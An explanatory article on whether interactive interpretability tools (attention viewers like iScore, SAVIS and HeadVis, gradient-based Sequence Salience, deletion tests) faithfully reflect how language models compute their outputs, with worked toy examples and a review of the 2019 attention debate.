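# Whether interactive explanation tools faithfully reflect how language models work

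## Background: what the tools show and what faithful means

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Interactive explanation tools let users click through information about this computation. Some colour the words of a prompt according to how much they affected the answer. Others list what the model's internal states appear to contain, or diagram the steps that led to a single output word. Developers use these tools to debug prompts, readers use them to check summaries against their sources, and researchers use them to study how the models work.

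A large model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes, and a screen has room for a few dozen items, so every such display leaves out nearly all of the computation. The tool's designers had to choose a method for reducing the computation to those few items. A display is faithful if what it shows still matches what the model computed, and a display that is clear, attractive and popular with its users can still be unfaithful.

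### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while "photoperiodism" may take several. The model has a learned list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and it first replaces every token in the text with that token's list. From then on, each position in the text has a list of fixed length, thousands of numbers long in a large model. This list is called the activation at that position.

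The activations then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(next layer) = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

Here *h* stands for the activations at all positions. The plus sign means that each part of the model takes the running activation as input and adds something to it, so the activation at any depth equals the original token lists plus everything earlier parts have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can describe what a single component contributes.

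Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head derives three shorter lists from the activation: a "query", a "key" and a "value". In a model that writes text, the head multiplies the query at each position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones. A function called softmax turns the results into shares that add up to 1, called attention weights. If the head gives "dog" a weight of 0.7 at the word "it", then 70 per cent of the mixture of values that the head adds at "it" comes from the position of "dog". A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that the word "dog" had much influence, because a value close to zero adds almost nothing, and after a few layers the activation at "dog" also contains information from other words.

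The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a large table of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function (the original design set negative results to zero), and multiplies the result by a second table. Attention mostly moves information between positions, while the MLPs transform it and supply much of the factual knowledge.

After the last layer, the model compares the activation at the final position with another learned list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The surrounding program picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

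A model writes a summary the same way. It receives the article and a request to summarise it, then produces one token at a time, with no separate summarising routine. A hundred-token summary takes a hundred rounds, and by the last round the input includes the ninety-nine tokens the model has already written. The question "why does the summary mention the lawsuit?" is therefore imprecise. Answering it with a tool requires choosing which tokens of the summary to explain and how to combine the explanations.

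### Three questions that a tool may answer

Tools differ most in the questions they are designed to answer. Three common questions are which parts of the input mattered, what the model's internal state contains, and which internal steps produced the output.

Some methods score each word or token in the input by how much it mattered to the output. The most direct method removes the token and measures how much the output changes. Others use the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in the input. Barez and colleagues point out that neither kind of score shows how the model processes the words it responds to. Different scoring methods can also disagree substantially about the same prediction.

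Researchers often train a probe to find out what information a model's internal state contains. They collect activations from many texts, label the texts (for example, as positive or negative film reviews), and fit a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activation. High accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the information from the activations, but the model itself may not use it.

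Tracing the internal steps is the most laborious of the three. Researchers identify a subset of the model's components and the connections between them, called a circuit, and then interfere with those components to see whether the output changes as expected. Even a well-tested circuit may be only one of several routes by which the model reaches the same output.

People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Suppose that a probe can read a job applicant's sex from the middle layers of a model that screens applications. This shows that sex is decodable from those layers, but it doesn't show that the model screens by sex, because a model could encode sex without using it in its decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain scan in which a dead fish appeared to respond to human emotions, lists this mistake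 among four basic ways in which explanations go wrong. It uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" to mean that the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. The same mistake happens with coloured text. A strong highlight on "not" in a film review is evidence that the word affects the verdict, but people readily take it as evidence that the model handled the negation correctly.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

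*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of how faithfulness differs from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Either can occur without the other. If developers train a text generator on explanations written by people and attach it to a classifier, its explanations will sound right but need not reflect how the classifier reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation.

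They conclude from this that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one. Comparing an explanation with the words a human expert would have marked does not help either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should show the wrong reasons.

Better performance by users is also not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so they would make better decisions with the tool than without it. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasons. In the Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore treats utility,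 meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a third property.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so somebody will eventually find an input on which any given method fails. They thought it more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs.

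Their definition can't be checked, because nobody can directly compare an explanation with a "reasoning process". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the developer Guide Labs, replaces the phrase with two conditions, both relative to a stated set of interventions (deliberate changes to the input or internal state).

The first condition, agreement, requires the scores in the explanation to predict the effects of the interventions. If a word has a score of 2.0, blanking it should lower the logit of the output by about 2.0, within a tolerance set by the definition. The second condition, validity, requires the interventions to be ones the model was trained to handle. A model that wasn't trained on sentences with gaps will still produce some output for one, but that output reflects how the model processes unfamiliar input and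 need not show what the missing word contributed.

Madsen and colleagues use these conditions to sort the common methods by how each falls short. Probes fail on agreement because information can be present without having any effect. Gradients also fail on agreement, since the response to a tiny change may differ from the response to removing a word. Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, fails on agreement too, because nothing in ordinary training ties that text to the computation. Deletion methods fail on validity.

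That last verdict seems too sweeping. Guide Labs trains its own model on text with masked tokens, so blanks are normal input for it, and the definition favours models of that kind. For an ordinary model, much depends on what someone deletes. An article missing one sentence still resembles plenty of its training text, but a sentence missing its verb is much more unusual.

The two conditions also don't cover labels. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its numerical score may correctly predict the effect of every intervention even though the label leaves out gender. They treat the accuracy of labels as a separate requirement, which matters for any tool that describes internal states in words.

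### How researchers test for it

The simplest tests work on the input alone. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines two of them. It is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Below, *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives its answer on the full text *x*, and *r* is the set of words that the explanation picks out.

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

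sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.6, and the words evidently mattered. If the highlighted words alone still give 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

DeYoung and colleagues compared several scoring methods on the same models, with random scores as a baseline. One of the methods, LIME, perturbs the input many times and fits a simple formula to the results. On film reviews, attention weights agreed with the human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores, so the more plausible highlights were less faithful by this measure. The models were small by today's standards, and DeYoung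 and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. Both faithfulness measures depend on how many words are removed, both involve running the model on text with words missing, and neither shows the steps between input and output.

Intervention on activations reaches those steps. A researcher stops the computation partway, sets some activation to zero or to its average, or copies in the value from a different text, and lets the model finish. A change in the output is direct evidence that the component has a causal role, which no probe can supply. Barez and colleagues set out three things to measure:

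- Agreement is the correlation, over many inputs, between the scores that an explanation assigns and the effects that the interventions have.
- Necessity is the fraction of performance that the model loses when the researcher replaces the chosen components. If a model gets 90 per cent of test sentences right, and 30 per cent after the replacement, necessity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67.
- Sufficiency is the fraction that remains when the researcher replaces everything else. The word has a different sense here from the one in *ERASER*, and high values are good.

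Small circuits seldom do well on every measure. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. If the output stays the same when a researcher disables a component, that does not prove the component was idle, because other components can take over (the "hydra effect"). Inserting an artificial value can also make the model follow a path it does not normally take, which changes the output for reasons unrelated to the original computation.

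A third test checks whether a method gives different results for a trained model and a random one. The researcher fills the same architecture with random weights and runs the same method on it. This network has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it learned must be an artefact. Several families of methods still produce convincing explanations for such networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. If *k* of *B* random copies do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1), so twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained model.

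A result that passes the test does not come merely from the architecture or the flexibility of the method. The paper rightly calls this a low bar, because an explanation may track something the model learned and still describe it wrongly. Failing the test also does not prove that the information is absent. For example, much of what a probe finds about parts of speech is available from the identity of the tokens, which can still be recovered from a model with random weights.

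The remaining test is whether a person can use the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who believes the explanation will expect the model to answer yes for penguins too. If the model correctly answers no, that still counts against the explanation, because it led the reader to expect a different answer.

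Precision is the share of such follow-up questions that the model answers as the reader expected. Generality measures the variety of questions the explanation lets a reader answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision did not correlate with plausibility.

Readers can often guess a model's answer without an explanation, which inflates the score. Two newer studies, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), therefore collect predictions twice, once without the explanation and once with it, and score the explanation only on the difference.

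Even so, an explanation can have faithfulness without simulatability, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues note that the full table of a model's weights is a perfectly faithful explanation, but no human could predict anything from it. Conversely, "It answers yes to most questions about birds" may let someone predict a model's answers very accurately, yet it contains no information on how the model arrives at them.

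### A toy model with two words

A very small example shows how a sound test can give a misleading answer. It is a version of one that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used against the scoring methods of their day. Imagine a model that flags a film review as negative if it contains "dull" or "tedious". Let *x*₁ be 1 if "dull" is present and 0 if not, let *x*₂ do the same for "tedious", and let the output be

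*f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

The review in question contains both words.

| Words left in the review | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Output *f* | Drop from the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" and "tedious" | 2 | 1 | – |
| "tedious" only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "dull" only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A tool that deletes one word at a time gives both words a score of zero, so its user concludes that the model flagged the review for some other reason. But the model added both words into its sum, and without them the output is 0. Gradients also give both words a score of zero, because lowering *x*₁ from 1 to 0.99 brings the sum to 1.99 and the output stays at 1. On the measures from *ERASER*, "dull" alone has a comprehensiveness of 0, which is as bad as a word with no influence, and a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect. Both results are correct, because the word was enough for the verdict but not necessary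 for it.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed instead to measure how far the output differs from its value at a reference point, here a review with neither word, and to divide that whole difference among the inputs. Their method gives each word 0.5, which implies that deleting "dull" will lower the output by 0.5, but the real drop is zero. No pair of scores can satisfy the agreement condition if the scores are simply added, because the single deletions require both scores to be 0 and the double deletion requires them to sum to 1. Jacovi and Goldberg found that all heat-maps of this kind rest on the assumption that different words contribute independently of each other, which is false here. A tool can avoid this problem by scoring pairs or groups of words, as Sun describes, or by stating which deletions its scores are meant to predict.

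A harder problem is that two programs can produce the same outputs through different steps. Suppose a second program checks for "dull" first, returns 1 if it finds it, and checks for "tedious" only if it does not. Its outputs match those of the first program in every row of the table, but on this review the first program used both words and the second never checked for "tedious". Deleting either word or both cannot distinguish the programs. Only examining their internal steps could. But two internal components may be redundant in the same way as the two words, and a researcher who disables them one at a time will then find that neither seems to matter.

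Real documents often repeat information. A news article may name a company in the headline, the first paragraph and a quotation, and a summary that includes the name will probably still include it if any one of those mentions is deleted.

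## iScore: attention maps and text edits for models that grade summaries

A model that grades text is easier to explain than one that writes it, because its output is a single number, so nobody has to choose which output word to explain. *iScore* (Coscia, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for explaining grading models, designed with "learning engineers", data scientists who make educational software. The engineers' product, iTELL, turns a static text into an interactive textbook. At the end of each section, the student writes a summary, and two language models grade it, one for content and one for wording.

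The models were trained on 4,690 summaries of 101 texts. Experts had marked each summary on six criteria, such as whether it captured the main idea and whether it avoided plagiarism. The team condensed the six marks into a content score and a wording score, and rescaled both so that 0 is the average score and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

### The grading model and its attention weights

Both graders are Longformers, a type of transformer for long inputs. Each has 12 attention layers with 12 heads per layer, and takes in the summary and the textbook passage together, up to a combined 4,096 tokens. In most related models, every token can use information from every other token, which requires much more computation as texts grow. A Longformer limits most tokens to a sliding window of 256 or 512 tokens. A few tokens have global attention, so they can use information from every position,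 and every position can use information from them. By default, the only such token is the classification token, a special marker at the start of the input that the model uses to produce its score.

Within those limits, each head computes its weights in the usual way. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

where *q*ᵢ is the query at position *i*, *k*ⱼ is the key at position *j*, *d* is the length of these lists, and the sum runs over all positions *m* that *i* can draw on. If there are three such positions and the scaled products are 2, 1 and 0, the weights come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention map shows these shares as colours. It is an exact record of numbers that the model computed, but each map covers one head in one layer. A passage and summary of 700 tokens together produce about 26 million weights,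 even with a 256-token window.

### The three views

The user pastes a textbook passage and any number of summaries into the Assignments Panel, edits the summaries and has the models score them again. The Scores Dashboard keeps the score of every version and plots it among the training summaries, with arrows from each version to the next. An engineer can already run informal experiments with these two views, such as copying sentences from the textbook, shuffling them and checking whether the grade improves.

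The third view, the Model Analysis View, contains two explanation methods. The first, which Coscia and colleagues call input perturbation, automatically edits the summary by masking each sentence or token in turn, replacing words with synonyms, or correcting the spelling. The tool rescores the summary after each edit and underlines the edited words in a colour that shows how much the score changed. The second method displays attention. When the user selects a token, heat maps show how much weight that token gives to the other tokens in each layer and head, and underlining shows the same weights in the text.

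The two displays look similar, but a dark underline in the text-edit display means that an edit changed the grade, while in the attention display it means that one head gave a token a large share of its attention. The automatic edits also don't change the textbook passage, so they can't show whether the model compares the summary with its source.

### A month with three engineers

Three engineers who had helped design iScore used it for a month. One noticed that in the last layers of the content model, the attention weights were high only near the selected token. He had expected tokens in the textbook passage to attend to the whole summary. He dragged a slider, watched the attention window move across the text, and realised that only one token had global attention. He gave global attention to the entire summary and retrained the model. Its r², the share of the variation in the experts' scores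 that the model accounts for, rose from 0.79 to 0.82. Coscia and colleagues report this as a gain of three percentage points in "accuracy".

The attention map faithfully showed the window, which was what mattered here, because no head can move information directly between two positions that the window separates. The engineer found a wrong setting, which he might also have found in the configuration file, and his discovery didn't depend on large weights marking important words. The gain was measured in a single comparison before and after retraining, and retraining alone can shift r² a little.

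Another engineer found that removing a summary's first sentence lowered some scores by nearly 90 per cent. That percentage is hard to interpret because zero on this scale is the score of an average summary. A fall from 2.0 to 0.2 is about three times as large as a fall from 0.68 to 0.07, yet both are about 90 per cent. The effect was still big enough to worry the engineers, who suspected that the models were concentrating on the start of the input, where the classification token sits. The retrained models did show a weaker effect. However, a first sentence also tends to state the main idea, which the experts had rewarded. Moving the sentence to the end of the summary might separate the effect of its position from that of its content, which deleting it can't do.

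In interviews, all three engineers called the perturbation view the most useful feature for building trust. One said the attention view had not made the model fully transparent. Another saw "a consistent noise in the attention" and could not tell which weights were significant.

These interviews are evidence about usefulness and trust from three people judging a tool they had helped to make, but they don't show whether its explanations are faithful. iScore could have supplied better evidence, because for the same summary it computes both the attention weight on each token and the change in score when that token is removed. Coscia and colleagues don't report comparing the two. The engineers' preference for the perturbation view was still reasonable, since it shows the measured effect of an actual edit. But it edits only one word or sentence at a time, so it misses repeated information, as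 the deletion test on "dull" and "tedious" did. Coscia and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### From a large weight to a small effect

The value vectors matter as well as the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position *i* as

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ⱼ is the activation at position *j*, and *f* turns it into a value vector and then projects that vector into the residual stream. Position *j* contributes the product *a*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ), but an attention map shows only the weight *a*ᵢⱼ. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

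Kobayashi and colleagues measured both factors in BERT, an older transformer related to the Longformer, on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Commas, full stops and separator tokens received large weights, but their vectors tended to be short, so they generally contributed little. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, which a map of weights can't show.

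During the iScore deployment, one engineer saw that punctuation marks always had dark underlines in the final layers and concluded that they contained a lot of information. But related models put large attention weights on punctuation whether or not it contributes much. Deleting the punctuation gave the engineer better evidence, because scores fell drastically. However, a summary with no punctuation is also unlike most of the model's training data, which may partly explain the drop.

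Even the length of *a*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ) measures only the size of what position *j* adds to the sum at one head. Contributions from different positions can cancel, and later layers may amplify the result or make no use of it.

### The dispute of 2019

Researchers had argued about attention maps for years before iScore. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

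Jain and Wallace's main models were BiLSTMs, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions and builds an activation for each word. A single attention layer then mixes the activations, and the model predicts from the mixture. They compared how attention ranked the words with rankings from gradients and from deleting one word at a time, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect. On film reviews, agreement was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion, and on a set of newsgroup posts it was near 0.1. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that agreement was lower with the BiLSTM because its activation for each word also contains information from the others.

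For the second condition, they froze the activations and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction was practically the same. Shuffling the weights on that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records. When a record indicated diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease.

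Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but criticized the second experiment. They argued that the weights come from a part of the model that was trained together with the rest, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced them with numbers chosen separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to produce the same output. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

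They first checked whether the models needed attention. On one news dataset, forcing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling weights that barely affect the score proves little, so they dropped both news datasets. They then retrained the same model from eight random starting points and found that the weights still varied widely on some texts.

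Next they trained a complete second model, an "adversary", to copy the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. This worked, although the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text. Finally they gave various sets of weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context, and measured how well it performed.

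| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film reviews | Single sentences from reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| The simpler model's own training | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| The original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights helped the simpler model most in all three columns, and the adversary's weights helped much less. On a fourth dataset, about anaemia, the adversary's weights did just as well as the originals. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. But the experiment measures how useful the weights are to a different model. The BiLSTM's weights could mark the right words even if its prediction depended mostly on information from elsewhere in the text that was encoded at those positions.

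The two papers agree more about faithfulness than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their own adversarial models are a reason for caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

### Attention in current language models

The models of 2019 had one attention layer just before the output, while current language models have hundreds or thousands of heads in a deep stack. Current models also put much of their attention on a token without content, called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that on a typical prompt, almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker that opens the text. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes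 that sinks persist even when the input is a string of random tokens, so a large weight on a sink doesn't reflect the meaning of the text.

Barbero and colleagues examined one head in the model Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head stays inactive by putting a large attention weight on the opening marker, which adds almost nothing because it has the shortest value vector. The marker still affects the computation as a whole. When they removed it, attention spread out and a one-word change to the prompt disturbed the other activations much more.

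In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested the causal question in models that generate text. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax, which raised the weights on these tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smallest Llama 3.2 model, and may have got worse in a larger Llama. In a fourth model, the gains and losses roughly cancelled. But inserting commas at clause boundaries helped the models predict later words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what their activations contain, and that how much attention they receive matters little.

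That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. In one model the average weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and the two Llama models had only two runs each. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions apart, while the missing improvements are at distances of 40 to 90.

More encouraging evidence comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They started from the fact that heads differ. When the model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about field goals in a football report, one head put its weight on the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two others put theirs on unrelated words. A plain average over heads mixes these together. Their method, AT2, gives each head *h* a coefficient θₕ and scores a part *s* of the input as

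score(*s*) = Σₕ θₕ × (weight that head *h* gives to *s*)

To find the coefficients for the attention heads, they hid a random half of the input 32 times for each of 2,000 texts, then fitted the scores to the resulting changes in the probability of the model's answer. On new texts, including news articles to summarise, AT2 predicted the effect of deletions about as well as methods that rerun the model dozens of times per text. Plain averaging across heads did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Attention weights can therefore help predict how removing part of the input affects the model's answer once deletion experiments have established which heads to count, but iScore's attention view leaves the choice of heads to the user.

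### Newer viewers: SAVIS and HeadVis

Long documents make the choice harder, and some newer tools make it for the user by a fixed rule. *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models* (Seo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAVIS, which scores each pair of sentences by the largest weight between any token of one and any token of the other, in any layer and any head. On a Wikipedia article, this reduces a grid of 2,233 tokens to one of 50 sentences. For two 20-token sentences in a model with 144 heads, it keeps one weight out of 57,600.

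Seo and colleagues chose the maximum so that a strong signal from one specialised head would survive, but the maximum also preserves a strong weight from a head that contributes nothing. In one of their case studies, Gemma 7B rated public comments on an environmental law, and the score between a rating and the sentence just before it was 1.0. They take this to mean that the sentence affected the rating, but a head that always attends to the previous token could produce the same score between any two neighbouring sentences.

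Low attention scores are somewhat more informative than high ones. A comment that began with strong support for the law got a rating of 0 for trust, and its first sentence scored only 0.06, meaning that no head in any layer gave any of its tokens a weight above 0.06. The sentence could still have influenced the rating through many small weights, or through other sentences whose representations already included its content. When the analysts changed the prompt to ask for reasoning before the rating, average accuracy rose from 77.5 to 94 per cent, but such prompts often help regardless of what an attention map shows.

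Seo and colleagues also had twenty people look for errors in the model's ratings of these comments. They found an average of 7.2 errors with SAVIS, 5.3 with the older token-level viewer BertViz and 1.5 without any visualisation. These counts measure the tool's usefulness rather than its faithfulness.

HeadVis, a tool from the AI developer Anthropic, shows what one attention head does across many texts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used the tool on Claude Haiku 3.5 and found that a head's behaviour on a narrow task is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. One head that earlier research had linked to measuring line width also connects the two parts of a year number, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. In its attention maps, the head appeared to handle all years from 1000 to 1999. When the team tested the years one by one in a fixed sentence, the head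 responded strongly only up to 1986.

Another head seemed to connect places at random. In one text it gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. HeadVis can break a weight down into pairs of features, which are directions in the activations found by a separate training process and usually given a short label. The top pair linked Ivory Coast to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". To test this link, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight fell to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. In 185 sentences that listed four cities of a country and one foreign city, the head gave more weight from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities 98 per cent of the time.

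A highlighted word can therefore be irrelevant even when its attention weight has a definite cause. These tests are also real interventions, but they measure the weight and do not show how the model's next word would change without the head.

HeadVis became available in June 2026 on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, report that it covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The open-source release of HeadVis lacks the box where users can type their own sentences, which Luger and colleagues used to work out what the place-name head was doing.

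## Sequence Salience: highlighting the prompt words that shaped an output

Sequence Salience lets the user select part of a model's output, then shades the earlier text according to its estimated influence on that part. An attention viewer, by contrast, shows users the weights and leaves them to work out how those weights affected the answer. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents the tool as an aid for people who write long prompts.

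Sequence Salience is a module of Google's open-source Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), now called the Learning Interpretability Tool. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a browser window that shows highlights, attention maps and accuracy tables next to an editor where users can change a text and see the new prediction. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* recommends Sequence Salience to developers for debugging prompts.

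The 2020 paper already used highlights to guess which words mattered, then checked the guesses by editing the text. A classifier rated the review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative, and the highlights picked out "not" and "ultimate". Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive. The edits are better evidence than the highlights because they show that the model responds to the negation in roughly the right way.

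Some errors have causes that highlighting the prompt can't reveal. When a summariser wrote that the cricketer Alastair Cook had lost the captaincy to a "former captain", the team searched the training data for texts with similar activations. The 25 closest texts contained "captain" 34 times and "former" 16 times, which suggests that the model picked up the wording as a habit in training.

Sequence Salience applies the same routine to models that write text. Each output token depends on the prompt and the output so far, so the shading covers both. The user chooses whether to shade tokens, words, sentences, lines or paragraphs, then edits the prompt, runs the model again and looks at the new shading.

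### A mistake in a restaurant prompt

The main example appears in both the paper and a Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial, *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*. A developer wants Google's small model Gemma 2B to recommend dishes, and writes a prompt with three worked examples. In one of them, the recommendation line mistakenly suggests onion soup to a customer who dislikes onions, even though the analysis line correctly notes that the soup contains them. Gemma then recommends quiche Lorraine to a customer who can't eat eggs.

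The developer selects this answer. In the tutorial, the task instruction is shaded darkest, followed by the analysis lines of the examples, with the onion soup line the darkest of these. The developer finds the wrong recommendation under that line and corrects it, after which Gemma answers correctly.

The map led the developer to the right example, but the analysis line it emphasised was correct. The mistake was in the next line, which had lighter shading, and correcting that line changed the answer. Neither account reports what happens if the developer edits the analysis line instead, so there is no evidence that it mattered more than the line with the mistake.

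According to the tutorial, the heat map looked "largely the same as before" after the correction, even though the answer had changed. Later the developer added two written principles to the prompt and moved them from the beginning to the end. This time the map changed dramatically, but the recommendation stayed much the same. Users can't tell from a map how an edit will change the answer, but neither result proves the maps wrong. A sentence can have as much influence as before but in the opposite direction, and a model can reach the same answer from different parts of a prompt.

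In another example, Gemma calculates a snack booth's profit as $995 instead of $895, and the shading is spread over many numbers. When the developer removes some calculator codes from the prompt, the shading concentrates on the numbers needed for the last step, but the result is still wrong. Influence from the right numbers is therefore not evidence that the model subtracts them correctly, even though the second map looks more like sensible reasoning. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most such methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and describe them as useful heuristics.

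### Two gradient scores for the toy model

Sequence Salience offers two scores, both based on gradients. Let *x*ᵢ be the list of numbers that represents token *i* at the model's input, and let *F* measure how well the model predicts the selected output. The scores are

gradient norm = ‖∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ‖

gradient-times-input = *x*ᵢ · ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ

The gradient norm measures only the size of the output's response to a tiny change in a token. Gradient-times-input can also be negative, when a token counts against the output. Both methods score all the earlier tokens in a single run of the model, and Tenney and colleagues chose them for their speed.

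Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a slower alternative called integrated gradients. It measures the gradient at many points between a neutral baseline *x′* and the actual input *x*, and averages the results:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. For text, the usual baseline replaces each token's list of numbers with zeros. In practice, programs approximate the integral with an average over 20 to 300 steps.

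The toy model that flags a review for "dull" or "tedious" shows the difference. Its output is *f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), and the review contains both words, so the input is (1, 1). At that input, the gradient for each word is 0, so gradient-times-input is also 0.

Integrated gradients follow a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through the points (α, α), where the sum is 2α. The output rises with the sum until α reaches 0.5, so the gradient for each word is 1. After that the output is flat and the gradient is 0. The gradient averages 0.5 over the path, and multiplying by the distance of 1 gives each word a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the output for this review and the output for one with neither word. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for any baseline if the function is smooth enough.

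So the same computation gives two different pictures, one with both words blank and one with both words shaded. The picture also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a review that already contains "dull", the path runs from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the output never changes, and "tedious" gets a score of 0.

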